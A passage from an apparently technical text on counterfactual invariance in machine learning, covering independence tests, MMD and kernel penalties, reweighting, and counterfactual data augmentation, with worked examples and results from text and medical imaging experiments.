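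If something unrecorded, such as technical skill, affects both the choice of department and admission, a different test is needed. For each department, this test adds the share of applicants who applied there and were admitted to the share who applied there and were rejected, using the higher of the men's and women's shares in each case. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the sum cannot exceed 1, because the applicants a department would admit and those it would reject are different people. Berkeley's six largest departments almost certainly pass this test. That is weak evidence of fairness, because when no department attracts more than half of the applicants of either sex, the sum cannot exceed 1 even if sex does have a direct effect.

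### A predictor that passes and always flips

The earlier coin-flip predictor behaves like this, and we can build a version of it in the numerical example. Add a third component N to the input, a fair coin unrelated to anything else. In a review, N might record whether the number of words is odd. Now let

f(X) = N XOR Z

f is 1 half the time for every combination of Y and Z, so it satisfies both f(X) ⊥ Z and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. It is 50% accurate however strongly Z and Y are associated, so it is also risk-invariant. But its prediction flips whenever Z flips, so it is not counterfactually invariant.

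The problem is visible in this formula, but for a neural network that takes text as input, nobody can write down the formula or the text that would have arisen under a different Z.

The predictor passes only because N is a fair coin. Suppose that N is 1 in 80% of cases on another website. Then f is 1 in 20% of cases with Z = 1 and 80% of cases with Z = 0, so the test fails. The predictor's accuracy now also depends on how often Z agrees with Y. It is 26% if they agree 90% of the time, and 74% if they agree 10% of the time. Repeating the test on data where other features have different frequencies can therefore reveal some predictors that pass only because Z's effects cancel out. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves a much stronger result for the class of models it studies, which is that all causal models compatible with ordinary data and two auxiliary environments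 give the same counterfactual answers.

Veitch and colleagues call their independence conditions "in some sense the closest proxy" for counterfactual invariance that observational data allow, but do not claim that the conditions are sufficient. They give two reasons. The conditions describe distributions rather than individual cases, and the graph may leave out a common cause of Z and X, which can hide even an average effect.

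Suppose half of all reviews are about books and half about clothes, and 75% of the book reviews but only 25% of the clothing reviews are positive. A classifier approves reviews at the following rates:

| | Negative review | Positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 30% | 50% |
| Clothes | 70% | 90% |
| All reviews | 60% | 60% |

If we made a negative review positive, its chance of approval would rise by 20 percentage points, whatever the product. The classifier still approves positive and negative reviews at the same overall rate, because most positive reviews are about books, and it approves book reviews less often. An analyst who has recorded the product type can adjust for it and find the effect.

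Group comparisons and edits to individual texts can also give different results for real classifiers. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, trained classifiers to predict occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. They measured the gap between how often the classifiers recognised men and women in the same occupation, and then how much the recognition rate changed when they swapped the gendered words in each biography. For nearly all occupations, the change from swapping was smaller than the gap between men and women. For a few, including DJs and pastors, the model favoured men by one measure and women by the other.

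Chen and colleagues also gave a simple word-count classifier zero weight on explicit gender words. Swapping those words then had no effect on its predictions, but the gap between men and women remained for most occupations. This is consistent with the theorem that invariance implies independence, because swapping gender words does not produce a full counterfactual. If the person's gender had been different, the biography might also have mentioned different achievements.

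### How much the measure-zero results matter

In the two-variable example, the four shares add up to 1, so the possible models form a solid tetrahedron with one response function at each corner. The models that pass the test have equal shares of copy and reverse, and they form a triangle inside the tetrahedron. The invariant models, in which both shares are zero, form one edge of that triangle. A model drawn at random from the triangle therefore has zero probability of being invariant.

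Fawkes and Evans prove the same for discrete models in general. Among the models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have zero volume. Independence and invariance are both polynomial equations in the model's probabilities, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. One model that satisfies the independences but is not invariant is therefore enough for the proof, and the two-variable example is such a model.

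A similar argument proves the result mentioned earlier, that in almost all discrete models invariant functions use only variables that Z does not affect. If a function uses some descendant D of Z, we can construct a model in which D switches with Z between two values for which the function gives different answers. The function is not invariant in that model, and therefore it is invariant in almost no model. There are only finitely many such functions, so the set of models in which at least one of them is invariant also has zero volume.

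Whether this matters depends on whether real models resemble random draws. The triangle has zero volume within the tetrahedron. If copy and reverse were both common, their shares would be very unlikely to match exactly, so a match suggests that both are zero. This is the usual defence of faithfulness, the assumption Anthis and Veitch need to treat independence and counterfactual fairness as equivalent. Someone who already thought Z might well have no effect on the prediction can reasonably become more confident of that after seeing a match.

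I find this convincing for relations that nobody arranged, but not for a predictor trained to pass the test. As Silva points out, enforcing independence can make one path from Z to the prediction cancel another, which faithfulness rules out. Such a cancellation would not be a coincidence, because training optimizes for independence.

### Assumptions that close the gap

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm satisfying f(X) ⊥ Z needs only a trivial modification to be counterfactually fair. Silva replies that their proof treats a mathematical construction as if it were a cause. In his test-score example, that would require assuming that a person keeps the same standing in the other group, and no experiment can check that assumption.

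Quinzan and colleagues state explicitly what they assume. Let W be the recorded variables on which the distributional version of invariance conditions. They prove that

if f(X) ⊥ (Z, W) | S, then P(f(X(z)) = ŷ | W = w) is the same for every z

under these assumptions:

- **The causal graph is known.** The analyst needs it to choose S, but does not need to know the equations.
- **S is a valid adjustment set for Z and W together.** It must deal with confounding between the label and all of these variables, not just Z. To apply the theorem to the text problems from Veitch and colleagues, one has to assume that nothing confounds Z and Y, which excludes one of the main sources of spurious association.
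- **The structural equations are injective in their noise.** Every variable in W other than Z must have all its direct causes in Z and W. Once we fix those causes, different noise values must give different results, so that we can work out the noise from the records. The equation X = αZ + e qualifies, because e = X − αZ. The response-function model does not, since a 1 observed when Z = 1 could come from either "always 1" or "copy".

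If the noise is known, the abduction step has no uncertainty, so each variable in W has a single value that it would have taken under a different Z. The proof can therefore replace the counterfactual with an intervention on Z and W together. Given S, the prediction depends on neither Z nor W, so the counterfactual prediction is the same for every z.

Injectivity would not be enough if f were independent only of Z. In the coin-flip model, the equation X = Z XOR U is injective, and a predictor that returns X is independent of Z, but its output always flips when Z is flipped. The theorem also requires independence from X, which rules out this predictor.

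This makes the condition very strict. If f is a fixed function of Z, W and S, it can be independent of Z and W given S only if it uses S alone. Suppose X = αZ + e and X causes Y, with no confounding. A predictor based on the residual e, like those of Kusner and colleagues, is counterfactually invariant but fails the condition, because e varies with X. The theorem is therefore more useful as the basis for a training penalty, which can reduce the dependence gradually, than for certifying a finished model. Quinzan and colleagues describe invariance as generally untestable from observational data, and measure it only where they have simulated or estimated the causal model.

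### Whether low error rules out cancellation

N XOR Z is right only half the time, so nobody would deploy it. The theorems from Fawkes and Evans place no condition on accuracy, so they leave open whether a predictor could pass the test, predict well and still flip often.

In the numerical example, we can limit how often changing Z flips a prediction. C alone is 80% accurate. A yes-or-no predictor with f(X) ⊥ Z | Y has the same accuracy whatever the association between Z and Y, so we can calculate its accuracy with Z as a fair coin unrelated to Y. Only C then carries information about Y, so the predictor is right 80% of the time when it agrees with C and 20% of the time when it disagrees. A predictor that is 77% accurate must therefore disagree with C in 5% of cases. If changing Z flips a prediction, one of the two predictions disagrees with C, so at most 10% of predictions can flip. A predictor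 that follows N XOR Z in a randomly chosen tenth of cases and C in the rest reaches this limit.

The same reasoning works for predicted probabilities in any purely spurious anti-causal problem where the input determines the core feature and Z is 0 or 1 equally often. If the predictor's expected squared error is ε above that of the best predictor based on the core feature, changing Z moves its predictions by at most 2√ε in root mean square. But an analyst can rarely use this bound with real data, because it requires knowing the lowest error that the core feature allows.

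When the features cause the label, requiring low error can make things worse. In the earlier example, clothes shoppers find a review helpful if it says how the item is made, while book buyers find it helpful if it discusses style. Half of all reviews are about books, and half of the reviews of each type of product discuss style. Suppose 90% of book reviews and 10% of clothing reviews are positive.

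A classifier that uses only the topic is invariant to sentiment but 50% accurate. A second classifier treats every positive review as a book review and every negative one as a clothing review, and is 90% accurate. It labels half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones helpful, so it passes f(X) ⊥ Z, the right test for this graph. But changing a review's sentiment always flips its prediction. Someone who chose the most accurate classifier that passes the test would choose this one.

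This cannot happen if the confounder's effect is additive, as in the accuracy guarantee from Veitch and colleagues, and the association is purely spurious. The best prediction from X and Z together is then g(X_Z^⊥) + m(Z), where m(Z) is the confounder's average contribution at that value of Z. If f(X) ⊥ Z, f cannot follow the variation in m(Z), and its expected squared error is

E[(f(X) − g(X_Z^⊥) − m̄)²] + a constant

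where m̄ is the average of m(Z). The minimum is at f(X) = g(X_Z^⊥) + m̄, which is invariant.

Outside these cases, the argument for trusting a pass rests on plausibility. An accidental cancellation is less likely because a network must combine Z with another feature in a precise way to compute something like N XOR Z, and stochastic gradient descent tends to learn linear shortcuts before XOR patterns. This is less reassuring when training penalizes the linear shortcut. In experiments by Veitch and colleagues, enforcing the right independence made text classifiers less sensitive to edits, but those edits changed only adjectives or artificial markers on common words.

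## Training with recorded spurious labels: penalties and reweighting

Satisfying an independence condition does not prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant, but an analyst can still use the condition as a target during training. Training this way requires Z to be recorded in the training data, but it does not require counterfactual inputs.

One way to use the recorded values of Z is to add a loss penalty that grows as predictions become more dependent on Z. The other is to reweight the training examples so that Z and Y are no longer associated.

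### Maximum mean discrepancy

Suppose a classifier gives every horror review a score of 0.5, but gives half of the romance reviews 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both genres average 0.5, so a penalty that compared only averages would be zero even though the score distributions differ.

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the averages of many functions of the score. For two distributions P and Q and a suitably bounded class of functions Ω,

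MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω] over all ω in Ω

For instance, the squared distance from 0.5 averages 0 for the horror reviews and 0.09 for the romances. If Ω is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

In practice a kernel supplies the class of functions. A kernel k(a, b) measures similarity, and the usual choice is exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), which is 1 when a equals b and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. With a kernel, no search over functions is necessary, because

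MMD² = average similarity within the first group + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The bandwidth has to suit the scale of the outputs. For the film scores, a bandwidth of 0.3 gives an MMD² of about 0.35, but a bandwidth of 10 gives less than a millionth, since all the scores then look nearly the same.

Veitch and colleagues use MMD to define two penalties for binary Y and Z:

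- marginal penalty: MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))
- conditional penalty: the same distance computed separately among cases with Y = 0 and cases with Y = 1, then added up

The first is zero when f(X) ⊥ Z and the second when f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Training minimises

cross-entropy + λ · penalty

and recomputes the penalty on each minibatch, the small set of examples used for one training step. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. If λ is very large, the easiest solution is to give every input the same prediction, which makes either penalty zero.

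The penalty has to match the causal graph. The numerical example is anti-causal, so it needs the conditional penalty, which is zero for the predictor based on C alone. The marginal MMD² for the same predictor is about 0.40 at a bandwidth of 0.3, so a strong marginal penalty would push training away from the predictor we want.

### Reweighting, step by step

A practical drawback of the conditional penalty is that it splits every minibatch into four groups, by Y and Z. Makar and colleagues give the example of a batch of 16 in which 10% of cases have Y = 1. That leaves about two examples for the Y = 1 half of the penalty, and these must still be divided by Z, so the estimate is mostly noise.

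Their own method avoids the split by first removing the association between Z and Y. In the unconfounded distribution P°, Z and Y are independent, so the core feature is independent of Z without conditioning on Y. The marginal penalty is then appropriate even for anti-causal data. The method has four steps.

1. **Compute the weights.** Each training example gets the weight u(y, z) = P(y)P(z)/P(y, z). This is how common its combination of Y and Z would be if they were independent, divided by how common it actually is. In the numerical example, where Z agrees with Y 90% of the time, the weights are as follows.

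| | Share of training data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1, Z = 1 | 45% | 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 | 25% |
| Y = 0, Z = 0 | 45% | 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 | 25% |
| Y = 1, Z = 0 | 5% | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 25% |
| Y = 0, Z = 1 | 5% | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 25% |

2. **Weight the loss.** Multiply each example's loss by its weight. When C and Z disagree, Z is right in 18% of all training cases and C in 8%. After weighting these become 10% and 40%. C's value is now right 80% of the time whatever Z is, so the predictor with the lowest weighted loss ignores Z.

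3. **Weight the penalty.** Write the predictor as a final classifier h on top of learned features φ(X), and minimise

   Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²

   where the MMD compares the weighted distributions of φ(X) for Z = 0 and Z = 1. In the weighted data C is 1 half the time for either value of Z, so features based on C no longer incur a penalty.

4. **Validate in two steps.** Train with several values of α and of the bandwidth. Compute the weighted MMD on each of several validation folds, and discard any setting for which a t-test finds the average significantly different from zero (p < 0.05). Among the rest, choose the one that predicts best.

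The first validation step is needed because a network can overfit the penalty, just as it can overfit the labels, leaving the MMD near zero on the training data but larger on new data. The test is rather lenient, though. With five folds, as in the experiments, a setting can pass because its MMD is small or because its MMD varies too much between folds for the test to detect anything.

### Why either part alone falls short

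The weights would be enough with unlimited data, but in a limited sample, most of the information about what happens when Z and Y disagree comes from a few heavily weighted examples. In the numerical example, a tenth of the data has half the total weight. By a standard rule of thumb, (Σu)²/Σu², 1,000 examples weighted this way are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones. That number would fall to about 40 if Z agreed with Y 99% of the time.

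Large networks add another difficulty because they can memorise the rare training examples that break the spurious correlation. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, and multiplying it by a large weight changes little. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network on 800 synthetic images of a small square. The label was the brightness of the square, and the brightness of the background predicted the label in 98% of cases, which left eight images in each of the two minority groups. With ordinary training, the network classified every training image correctly, including those sixteen, but got only 1.8% right in the worst group of the test set.

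Without the weights, the penalty can rule out the best risk-invariant predictor. Makar and colleagues prove for linear models that this predictor has a marginal MMD above zero when Z and Y are associated in training. Forcing the MMD below that level reduces accuracy. In the unconfounded distribution, the MMD can be forced to zero without ruling out the best predictor.

Adding the penalty to reweighting restricts the model even before it has learned anything from the rare cases. Let Δ be the difference between the average input with Z = 0 and the average input with Z = 1. For a linear model, keeping the MMD below τ limits the component of the weight vector along Δ to τ/‖Δ‖. In a bird classifier, this restricts the part of the model that distinguishes water from land.

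The restriction shrinks the set of functions that training can choose from. Statisticians measure such a set by its Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well its functions can fit random labels. Let A be the limit on the size of the weight vector, B_⊥ the largest extent of the inputs along Δ, and B_∥ their largest extent in the other directions. The upper bounds are then

- without the penalty: A√(B_∥² + B_⊥²) / √n
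- with the penalty: (A·B_∥ + τB_⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n

If B_∥ is 3, B_⊥ is 4 and τ is 0, the penalty lowers the bound from 5A/√n to 3A/√n, so 36% of the data would give the same guarantee. Both are upper bounds, so the actual reduction in data needed may differ. Still, the comparison explains why the penalty can help even when Z and Y are unrelated in training, and why it should help most when Z controls a large, consistent part of the input.

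Another result is that if the MMD under P° is at most τ, the expected loss under any other distribution in the family exceeds the loss under P° by less than 2τ. The proof assumes that the features determine the label exactly, so the result doesn't apply to the numerical example, where C is right only 80% of the time. Without that assumption, features can be independent of Z overall but depend on it in opposite directions when Y = 0 and when Y = 1.

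### Kernel penalties for variables without groups

If Z has m values, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of groups to compare. A continuous Z, such as age or an object's horizontal position in an image, doesn't divide the data into groups. Counterfactually Invariant Prediction, a training method from Quinzan and colleagues, handles such variables with a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC).

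This measure represents a distribution by its *kernel mean embedding*, a function that gives, for every point, the average similarity between that point and a draw from the distribution. Let W be the observed variables on which the definition of invariance conditions, and S the adjustment set. For each value s of S, the HSCIC is the distance between

- the embedding of the joint distribution of the prediction and (Z, W) given S = s, and
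- the product of their two separate embeddings given S = s.

For Gaussian and many other kernels, the distance is zero for almost every s exactly when f(X) ⊥ (Z, W) | S, the sufficient condition in the paper's theorem. If S is continuous, hardly any examples share the same s, so the method estimates the embeddings by kernel ridge regression, which pools examples with similar values of S. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus γ · HSCIC.

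The right γ depends on how much accuracy the analyst will give up, so no dataset can determine it. Quinzan and colleagues suggest training an unpenalised model first, choosing a tolerable drop in accuracy, such as five percentage points, and then searching between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴ for the largest γ that stays within that limit. They warn that driving the penalty to zero usually leaves a predictor too inaccurate to be useful. Computing the penalty also made training between two and several hundred times slower, although approximations to the kernel reduce the slowdown.

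Most of the cost comes from regressions that have to be repeated whenever the network changes. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, found a way to do the regression once, before training starts, when the target is φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y. They start from an older theorem, by which this independence holds exactly when

E[ g(φ(X)) · (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y]) ] = 0

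for all functions g and h with finite variance. The expression in the inner brackets is what remains of Z after subtracting what Y predicts about it. It does not involve the network, so a single regression on held-out data can supply it. The resulting penalty, CIRCE (conditional independence regression covariance), uses kernels to cover all g and h at once. HSCIC needs three regressions, two of them on every minibatch.

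In the numerical example, the simplest choice is to let g be the prediction and h be Z. The average of Z is 0.9 when Y = 1 and 0.1 when Y = 0. The expectation above is then 0.09 for a predictor that outputs Z and zero for one that outputs C.

*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) uses this simple product alone as a penalty. It takes little compute, but it can be zero without conditional independence. If a score rises with Z among cases with Y = 1 and falls equally with Z among cases with Y = 0, the two effects cancel. CIRCE detects this dependence because h may depend on Y. Pogodin and colleagues report that CIRCE did better than earlier methods in tests that included benchmarks from Quinzan's group.

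### Text: the BERT experiments of 2021

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties on BERT, a language model then commonly used as a starting point for text classifiers. For the first test they needed reviews whose counterfactuals they knew exactly, so they made Z artificial. They took the first twenty tokens of each Amazon clothing review, flipped a coin to set Z, and added one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words depending on Z, so "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". The label was whether the review gave four or five stars. They then selected reviews so that Z agreed with the label only 30% of the time, which left 13,315 reviews for training.

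Swapping the suffixes gives the review that would have existed under the other value of Z. The swap changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but left accuracy very low. A low rate of changed labels means little without the accuracy, because a classifier that barely responds to the text will pass any swap test.

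This is direct evidence of instance-level change, and it favours the penalty that fits the graph. But the case is about as easy as one could construct, because the two suffixes are plainly visible in the text, nothing else about the review depends on Z, and a 70/30 association is mild compared with those in later benchmarks.

The second set of tests used the real text of the reviews, with the star rating as Z, standing in for sentiment. There were two tasks:

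- **Causal direction:** predict whether readers found the review helpful. The researchers set separate vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so that 30% of the positive ones and 70% of the negative ones counted as helpful.
- **Anti-causal direction:** predict whether the product carries the tag "Clothing", with an association of the same strength created by selection.

The experiments approximated counterfactuals by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap on both tasks. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than no penalty at all. So the wrong penalty can increase sensitivity to the spurious variable as well as waste information, though swapping adjectives is a crude way to change the sentiment of a review.

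The same classifiers were then tested on data in which the association ranged from its training level to its reverse. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance once 80% of the positive reviews counted as helpful. Classifiers with a small value of the matching penalty lost less accuracy under the shift but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. This test measures accuracy under shift, not whether individual predictions change when the spurious variable does.

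The last dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, which makes the problem anti-causal, and they often used words like "not" when writing contradictions. When Z was the presence of such words, the conditional penalty greatly raised accuracy in the worst group defined by Y and Z and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, so its accuracy in the worst group was zero. The experiment did not include edited sentences, so it did not test whether individual predictions change when these words are added or removed.

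### Birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues measured only accuracy under shift in their experiments. They pasted photographs of gulls and warblers onto pictures of water or land and trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to tell the birds apart. The background was unrelated to the bird in one training set and matched it 90% of the time in another. They repeated the experiments twenty times.

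When bird and background were unrelated, the penalised networks still did better than the others, as the complexity bounds suggest. With the 90% association, the full method did best, especially on test sets far from the training distribution. Removing one component at a time showed that the weighted penalty contributed most and two-step validation helped further. Strictly enforcing the unweighted penalty made the predictor fairly robust to changes in the test distribution, but its performance was consistently poor.

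The researchers had chosen the backgrounds in these pictures because they were easy to recognise. On the original, messier backgrounds, the advantage in the unrelated case disappeared, although the results for the 90% association mostly held. Water that looks like land is both a weaker shortcut and a noisier record of Z, so the penalty can help less.

In the chest X-ray test, which is closer to a real application, the task was to detect pneumonia, with sex as Z. The researchers removed enough healthy women from the training data that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. A healthy woman therefore counts 21 times as much as a woman with pneumonia under the weight formula. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

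| Training method | Association as in training | Association removed |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| unweighted marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| weights and weighted penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The full method is clearly best after the shift, but it is not risk-invariant, since its score falls by 0.10. The conditional penalty is much closer to risk-invariant, with a fall of 0.02, but it starts lower and still ends up below the full method. The baseline, ordinary training, should do well on data like its own, so it is odd that it scored 0.15 below the weighted version there. Its results also varied a great deal across only five runs. The comparison with weights alone, 0.75 against 0.69, is therefore more informative.

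### Simulated counterfactuals, shapes and census records

In the 2024 version of their paper, Quinzan and colleagues used simulated or estimated causal models to measure how much the prediction for an individual case changes when Z changes. For each case, they set Z to many different values and computed the variance of the resulting predictions, then averaged these variances over cases. The average is zero for a counterfactually invariant predictor.

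On simulated data, with 10,000 cases per setting, this variance fell and squared error grew as γ rose. The HSCIC tracked the variance closely, which is useful because analysts can compute the HSCIC from ordinary data but not the variance. However, the simulations that showed this agreement were designed around the method's own causal graph. The method also worked when Z had 10 or 50 components.

The penalty was compared with two approaches from Kusner's work on counterfactual fairness. Using only variables that Z does not affect gave zero variance by design, but a larger error than the penalty gave at almost zero variance. Using residuals, which assumes additive effects, did worse on both error and variance in a simulation where the effects were not additive. The penalty lets the analyst choose from a range of tradeoffs between error and variance, while each older method offers only one.

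The image test used dSprites, a collection of simple black-and-white shapes, with a simulated outcome and the shape's horizontal position as Z. A stronger penalty again made the predictor almost completely invariant to Z but increased its error.

For the Adult census data, the task was to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, with gender and age as Z. No true counterfactuals exist for these people, so the researchers assumed a causal graph and fitted a neural network to estimate the rest of the model. The penalised predictor approached invariance, as measured with this estimated model, at about the same accuracy as a predictor using only variables that Z does not affect. A predictor that left out gender and age was more accurate than the penalised one at all but the weakest penalties. An error in the assumed graph would invalidate the invariance figures but not the accuracy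 figures.

### Comparisons with simple balancing

A much simpler way to use the recorded Z is to make the four combinations of Y and Z equally common, by repeating examples from rare combinations or discarding examples from common ones. When each label and each value of Z makes up half the data, as in the numerical example, this matches the weights above. Balancing has to use both Y and Z. In that example, Z is already split evenly, so balancing Z alone would change nothing. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that reweighting methods can define groups by attribute and label together, whereas methods that build Z into the model usually define them by attribute alone.

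Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared balancing with several penalties on three image datasets. In each, Z matched the label in 95% of training cases and in 5% of the "reversed" test cases. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with sex as Z. Besides AUROC, they measured how often a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the features used for the diagnosis. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

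| Training method | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, reversed test set | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 79% | 46% | 85% |
| balancing by oversampling | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| adversarial penalty | 83% | 64% | 69% |
| adversarial penalty and balancing | 85% | 72% | 61% |
| distance-correlation penalty | 79% | 49% | 76% |
| distance correlation and balancing | 88% | 85% | 54% |
| mutual-information penalty | 88% | 85% | 52% |

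The adversarial method trains a second classifier to predict Z from the features, and trains the features to make its predictions inaccurate. The other two penalties split the features into a part for the diagnosis and a part for sex, and reduce the statistical dependence between the two parts.

Balancing alone produced most of the improvement. The distance-correlation penalty achieved almost nothing on unbalanced data but gained 36 points on the reversed test set when the data were balanced, as the theory of reweighting predicts. The mutual-information penalty did as well without balancing as with it. This is harder to explain, because if the two parts predict associated labels, they cannot both predict well and be independent.

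On the X-rays, the best combination beat plain balancing by one point, well within the variation between runs. On retinal scans with artificial noise as Z, it reached 98% on the reversed test set, compared with 90% for balancing alone. On handwritten digits with line thickness as Z, no method helped substantially until the association exceeded 85%.

The benchmark also included an MMD penalty, which reached only 49% on the reversed X-rays. This result is not evidence against the 2021 and 2022 penalties, because they compare different distributions. Müller and Berens used MMD to make the distributions of the two feature parts similar, but two variables can have the same distribution and be completely dependent, for example when one is a copy of the other. The earlier penalties compare the distributions of one set of predictions or features across values of Z, and equality of those distributions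 implies independence from Z.

The last column of the table measures how often sex could be recovered. After balancing, it was still recoverable two times out of three, although diagnostic accuracy barely fell when the association reversed. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes the general point that high accuracy in the worst group does not guarantee that a network's features are invariant. However, features may contain Z while the final classifier ignores it. Counterfactual invariance is a property of the prediction, so leftover information about sex is a reason to test further but is not in itself a violation.

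Balancing is weakest when the rare combinations are very rare. Delzer and Bender tested two group-based methods on nine versions of five image datasets, most of them with eight training images in each minority group. The first method retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. The second, Group DRO, gives more weight during training to the groups that currently have the highest loss. On tissue slides where the colour cast of the hospital's images predicted cancer, average accuracy across the four groups rose from 55% to 63% with last-layer retraining and to 73% with Group DRO. On the synthetic squares, last-layer retraining gained one point.

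The balanced set in those cases had 32 images, and it reused training images the network had already memorised, although the method's inventors recommend new ones. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this put the method at a disadvantage. On a dataset of ovarian follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images, the same method raised average accuracy from 73% to 83%, one percentage point below the best method tested. In the small datasets, the validation data contained two images per minority group, so choosing settings was close to guesswork, and two-step validation would have the same problem.

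Reweighting also does not always help when the label is a number. In a regression comparison from *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), it left overall error almost unchanged, at 0.34 compared with 0.33 for ordinary training, and raised the error for the attribute value with the worst performance from 0.50 to 0.58. It mostly redistributed the error, which on average fell where training examples were few or absent and rose from 0.20 to 0.33 where they were plentiful.

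All these methods need recorded values of Z for at least part of the data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses group labels only for the validation set, and reports worst-group accuracy that matches or exceeds that of several methods with labels for all the training data. Inferring the labels automatically is less reliable. Delzer and Bender tried to do so by clustering maps of which pixels the network relied on, and got usable labels for only five of their nine dataset versions. The method with the highest average accuracy in six of the nine needed no group labels. It added edited images to the training data, along with a teacher's judgement of whether each edit had changed the true label.

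## Training and predicting with counterfactual pairs

Training on edited images can directly teach a network what to ignore. If the same bird appears once over water and once over land with the same label, the background cannot determine the label. Penalties and reweighting rely instead on statistics about different birds, and a penalty also has to match the causal graph. With pairs, the analyst can often do without the graph, but someone has to make or collect versions of an input that differ only because Z differs.

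### What perfect edits would achieve

Wang and Veitch call a transformation of the input *label-preserving* if it always turns X(z) into X(z') for some z'. Brightening a retinal photograph qualifies if room lighting is the spurious variable, but erasing a broken blood vessel does not. They prove that if a set of such transformations covers every value of Z, there are two ways to recover the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the original data:

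- add the transformed copies to the training data with their original labels and train as usual, provided the association is purely spurious; or
- train on the original data, but force the learned features to be identical for all versions of the same input.

This holds for all three families of causal graphs. In the numerical example, suppose we give every training case a twin with the same C and Y but the opposite Z. Z agrees with Y in 90% of the originals and 10% of the twins, or 50% overall, while C still agrees with Y 80% of the time. In ordinary training, using Z then no longer helps to predict Y.

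Adding copies works only if the association is purely spurious. Suppose that horror reviews always state the rating, romance reviews never do, and nothing else in the text is informative. Rewriting a horror review as a romance review then removes the rating. A classifier trained on both versions will use the rating when it is present and guess otherwise, so its predictions will depend on genre. Forcing the two versions to have identical features removes this dependence, but only by preventing the classifier from using stated ratings.

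The theorem covers invariance but not accuracy in new settings. In the earlier example, where clothes shoppers and book buyers want different things from a review, even perfect edits of sentiment would produce the classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

### What real edits get wrong

Some edits change the content that matters. In Wang and Veitch's example, recolouring a bird may turn it into a different species. Other edits miss part of what Z affects, such as replacing Adam Sandler with Hugh Grant in a review but leaving the rest unchanged. Networks can also memorise the transformations they were trained on and remain sensitive to slightly different ones.

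If the editor fails on some inputs, training on the edited copies removes only part of the predictor's dependence on Z. Suppose the editor in the numerical example returns the input unchanged half the time. Z then agrees with Y in 50% of the copies and 70% of the combined data. As in the earlier case with 70% agreement, the best yes-or-no rule follows C, but the predicted probabilities still depend on Z.

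An editor can also confuse Z with something correlated with it. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, wanted to predict diagnoses from clinical notes without relying on the caregiver's writing style. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this caregiver's notes may invent blood pressure readings for other patients, as if they were a matter of style.

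Their remedy is to show the language model notes that the target caregiver wrote about patients with similar records, and ask it to rewrite the original note in that caregiver's style. This relies on an assumption familiar from medical statistics, that among patients with the same recorded data, which caregiver wrote the note is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. On notes from a different distribution, classifiers trained with these rewrites were more accurate than those trained with standard invariance methods.

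Feder and colleagues also prove that accurate edits can need less data than reweighting. In the numerical example, 1,000 reweighted cases provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, whereas editing keeps all 1,000 cases and adds an edited copy of each.

### Removing the directions in which pairs differ

Pairs can also be made without editing, by imaging the same subject twice. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, suggest X-raying the same patient on two machines or photographing the same specimen through two microscopes. Nobody needs to know how the two images differ, as long as the difference is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

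Their method, Noisy Counterfactual Matching, uses pairs to train a linear predictor θᵀx.

1. **Subtract.** Take the difference between the two inputs in each pair.
2. **Find the main directions.** Make the differences the columns of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives the direction along which the differences are largest overall, then the largest at right angles to it, and so on. Keep the first r directions.
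3. **Bar the predictor from using them.** Minimise the ordinary training loss subject to θᵀq = 0 for each direction q that was kept. Moving an input along q then leaves the prediction unchanged.

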